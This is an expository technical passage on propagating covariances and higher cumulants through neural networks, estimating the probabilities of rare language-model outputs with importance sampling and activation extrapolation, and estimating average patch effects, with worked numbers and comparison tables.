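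Jochen Gast and Stefan Roth used such formulas in 2018 to carry means and variances through deeper networks, but they left out covariances, which can cause large errors. If 100 activations each have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, their sum has a variance of 1,090, but ignoring the covariances gives 100.

Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, supplied the missing formula. Let f be the activation function, and let C be the covariance of two jointly normal inputs. The covariance of the outputs is

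c₁d₁C + c₂d₂C²/2! + c₃d₃C³/3! + …

Here cₖ is the average of the kth derivative of f over the distribution of the first input, and dₖ is the same average for the second. For a function with a kink, cₖ is the kth derivative of the average output with respect to the input's mean. The first term is the delta method with the average slope instead of the slope at the mean. For two ReLUs with standard normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the first term is 0.125, the first two terms sum to 0.1449, and the exact covariance is 0.1453.

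Wright and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. They added normally distributed noise to an image and compared the calculated variances of the ten output scores with those from 75,000 samples. The sampled variances were on average 0.1% to 0.9% higher than the calculated ones, compared with 38% to 73% higher for an earlier method that approximated the network by linear pieces. Noise around a single image is an easy case because the input really is normal.

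### Carrying higher cumulants

Covariance propagation treats every layer's inputs as normal, so it discards their skewness and all later cumulants. In May 2026 researchers at the Alignment Research Center, an organisation that works on AI alignment, published a method that keeps some of them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, consider an MLP with randomly drawn weights and independent standard normal inputs. Their method takes the weights of one particular network and estimates its average output without running it on any input:

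1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. The covariance matrix is the identity, and all other cumulants are zero.
2. Multiply by the weights. A joint cumulant of order k involves k activations, as a covariance involves two, so this step multiplies the cumulants of order k by k copies of W. It is exact.
3. Estimate the cumulants of the activation function's outputs, using a Hermite expansion.
4. Keep only the cumulants up to a chosen order K, and go back to step 2 for the next layer. After the last layer, return the means.

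The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes this as alternating between an exact step and a step that simplifies the result, to keep the calculation from growing too large.

A Taylor series describes a function near one point. A Hermite expansion instead approximates it over the whole normal distribution of its input. If x is the input in standard deviations from its mean, the expansion is

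f ≈ c₀ + c₁σx + c₂σ²(x² − 1)/2! + c₃σ³(x³ − 3x)/3! + …

with the same average derivatives cₖ as before. Stopping at any degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error under the normal distribution. For a ReLU with a standard normal input, the terms up to x² are 0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1), which account for 97% of the output's variance despite the kink.

When x is normal, every term after the first averages to zero, but when x is skewed, x³ − 3x averages to the skewness κ₃, which changes the mean output by c₃κ₃/6. Suppose f equals 1 when x exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. If x is standard normal, the average of f, which is the probability that x exceeds 3, is 0.00135, and c₃ is 0.0355. A skewness of 0.1 adds 0.00059 to that probability, a 44% increase. This is the same as Edgeworth's correction for the tail.

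Wu and colleagues calculate the joint cumulants of several neurons by summing products of Hermite coefficients and input cumulants over all the ways of linking the neurons together. The covariance formula above is the special case with two neurons and normal inputs.

Stopping at order K works in wide networks because each neuron's input is a sum over the whole previous layer. As the width n grows, the distribution of these sums gets closer to normal and their higher cumulants shrink. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, or 1/16 for a width of 256.

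### When the same neuron appears twice

A joint cumulant can also include the same neuron more than once. The simplest example is a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself and doesn't shrink as the network widens.

This affects how many terms of the covariance formula are needed. For two different ReLUs whose standard normal inputs have a correlation of 1/16, the first term alone underestimates the covariance by only 2%. For the variance of a single ReLU, the correlation is 1, and the first term gives 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too small for every neuron, whatever the width.

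Wu and colleagues avoid the problem by making a separate Hermite expansion for each power of the activation function. The variance of a neuron's output is the average of f² minus the square of the average of f, and for a normal input both averages are one-dimensional integrals. For the ReLU they give 0.5 − 0.159, the correct 0.341. At third order, if A and B are the outputs of two neurons, then

κ(A, A, B) = κ(A², B) − 2κ(A)κ(A, B)

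so every cumulant on the right involves two different neurons or only one output. The same rearrangement works at higher orders.

When K is odd, the method also tracks the sum of the cumulants of order K + 1 in which the neurons appear in matching pairs. For K = 1 this is the sum of the variances, which is used to estimate how widely each neuron's input varies. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error no longer fell as the network became wider, and the method was not competitive with sampling.

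### Accuracy and cost

Estimating an average output by sampling, with a mean squared error of ε², takes about 1/ε² inputs. Each input requires about n² operations, so the total is of order n²/ε². Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/nᴷ. For K ≥ 3, storing the highest-order cumulants in factorised form reduces the computation by a factor of n without changing the answer.

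Wu and colleagues prove that this version needs only about n/ε² operations, n times fewer than sampling. The theorem applies when the number of layers is fixed, the activation functions are polynomials and ε² is at most of order 1/n². For larger errors, they prove only that the basic version matches sampling. These formulas omit constants that grow with depth, so the theorem doesn't establish how wide a network must be for the method to be worthwhile.

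They measured this on ReLU networks with a width of 256, counting arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Factorised cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

For comparison, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws do, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

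Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of their method grows like (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree. Doubling the depth would then multiply the error by 16 when K is 4, while the error of sampling doesn't increase with depth. In narrow networks, adding more cumulants can make the estimate worse, as adding terms to a series can when the terms aren't small. The method's advantage is also smaller in running time than in number of operations, because the program spends most of its time on a small, inefficient part of the calculation. The Alignment Research Center has since run a public challenge on deeper networks, for which *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) proposed a calibrated version of the method.

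### Probabilities too small to sample

Sampling is especially poor at estimating small probabilities. Suppose a researcher draws N samples to estimate the probability of an event, and the true probability is 1/(100N). About 99% of the time the estimate is zero, and otherwise it is at least 100 times too high. The root-mean-square error is ten times the true probability, which is worse than always guessing zero.

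Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function of their networks with a threshold at 3 and estimated how often each output would exceed it. With K = 3, their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of around two in a million, a hundredth of the smallest probability that many samples could detect. It remained the best method tested down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million.

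The second-best method used samples to estimate the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input, then applied the same Hermite correction. Fitting a normal distribution came third, so including skewness helped, and propagation estimated it more accurately than sampling. At still smaller probabilities, no method did much better than guessing zero, just as the Edgeworth series becomes unreliable far into a tail.

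### Importance sampling and exponential tilting

Exponential tilting also gives a better way to sample. Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution q in which the event is common, then weights each occurrence by p/q, the ratio of its original probability to its new one. The weighted average is unbiased for any q that can produce every input that causes the event.

For the ten machine parts with an average lifetime of 1 year, the probability that the sample average exceeds 2 years is 0.005. With 1,000 ordinary samples, the standard error of the estimated probability is 45% of its value. Drawing the lifetimes from the tilted distribution, which has a mean of 2 years, and applying the weights reduces the standard error to 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 49,000 samples to match that.

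Wu and Hilton (*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, 2024) applied this idea to small transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew each input token independently from a fixed distribution, such as Spanish tokens or words from Python code, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability, measured with 4.3 billion samples, was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

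Their first method changes the probability of each token x at position i to

qᵢ(x) ∝ pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

The score sᵢ(x) is a gradient-based estimate of how much that token would raise the target's logit, averaged over inputs drawn from q. Since q and the scores depend on each other, the method updates them in turn. Wu and Hilton call q a Boltzmann distribution, but it has the same formula as exponential tilting, with 1/T in place of t. If the logit were exactly the sum of the token scores, sampling from q would be the same as tilting the logit's distribution. Daniels chose t so that the tilted mean equalled the value of interest, whereas Wu and Hilton chose T by trying nine values on more probable tokens.

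The method uses the gradient only to choose the sampling distribution q, and still runs the model on every sampled input. An inaccurate gradient therefore makes the estimate more variable but doesn't bias it. Similarly, an inaccurate attribution patching estimate leads to unnecessary exact patches but doesn't change their results. With a limited number of samples, though, a poor q may yield no inputs on which the model produces the target token, and the estimate will be zero.

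A method that scores each position separately also can't represent a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. Wu and Hilton's second method therefore tilts by the actual logit, with q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(M(x)/T), where x is now the whole input and M is the target's logit. It samples from q with a random walk. At each step it uses the gradient to propose a new token at one position, runs the model, and accepts or rejects the change.

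### Extrapolating from ordinary activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be impossible even when the probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input with a chosen hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives the probability of that hash.

Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from activations on ordinary inputs, using two methods. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines the first part from every input with the second part from every other, which turns 65,000 activations into about four billion artificial ones. This method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts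 may still depend on each other, in which case some combinations are unrealistic. More samples improved the method only up to a point, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

They scored each estimate by a loss that depends on its ratio to the true probability. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The averages over eight input distributions were:

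| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate token scores | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Separate token scores worked best for the one-layer model, and the random walk worked best for the other two. Wu and Hilton suggest that in larger models, linear approximations are less accurate and interactions between tokens matter more.

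An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so before scoring they adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They found that without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to overestimate probabilities.

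Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A probability of one in 100 million, for example, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten. The method starts with simulated activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with recombined activations on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombining activations did better, because an estimate that is usually too high avoids that penalty. Their method also depends on a fitted distribution of activations, which can misrepresent the tail.

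### Trained networks and average patch effects

The theorem for cumulant propagation covers random networks with normal inputs, not trained language models. Training can create dependencies between weights, so the covariances between neurons may not shrink as a network gets wider. Text also isn't normally distributed. The formulas above apply to one neuron at a time, but the softmax in an attention head acts on many scores together. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents the result as an early step towards methods for other networks.

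Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the network stopped being random as it learned. They suggest treating trained weights as a structured part plus a random part, but leave this for future work.

In principle, such methods could estimate the average effect of a patch, which is a difference between two expectations:

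average effect = E[score with the patch] − E[score without it]

The closest precedents concern a network's inputs. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, estimate the average output when one input is fixed at a value α and the others vary as they do in the data:

E[output] ≈ f(m) + ½ Σⱼₖ Hⱼₖ Cov(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here f is the whole network, m is the vector of average inputs with the fixed one replaced by α, and H is the Hessian at m. They then subtract the formula's average over the possible values of α. The formula is the second-order delta method's estimate of a mean. For example, if the output is x₁x₂² and x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, the slope with respect to x₁ is zero at the average input. The formula still correctly gives an average output of α when x₁ is fixed at α. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023)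 uses the same expansion when changing one input also changes others.

The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and the second-order correction in a single expansion at the average input disappears. Hermite expansions avoid this problem by averaging derivatives over a distribution, which includes the effect of the kinks between the linear pieces.

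No published work seems to apply either approach to patches inside a language model. Researchers instead average first-order estimates over prompts. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), for example, does this with gradients modified much as RelP modifies them.

Exact patches would also be hard to improve on for this purpose. The runs with and without the patch use the same prompt, so much of the variation between prompts cancels in the difference. If the standard deviation across prompts is 3 for scores but only 0.5 for patch effects, exact patches on 100 prompts give the average effect with a standard error of 0.05. Two separately calculated expectations with independent errors would each need to be accurate to about 0.035 to match that.
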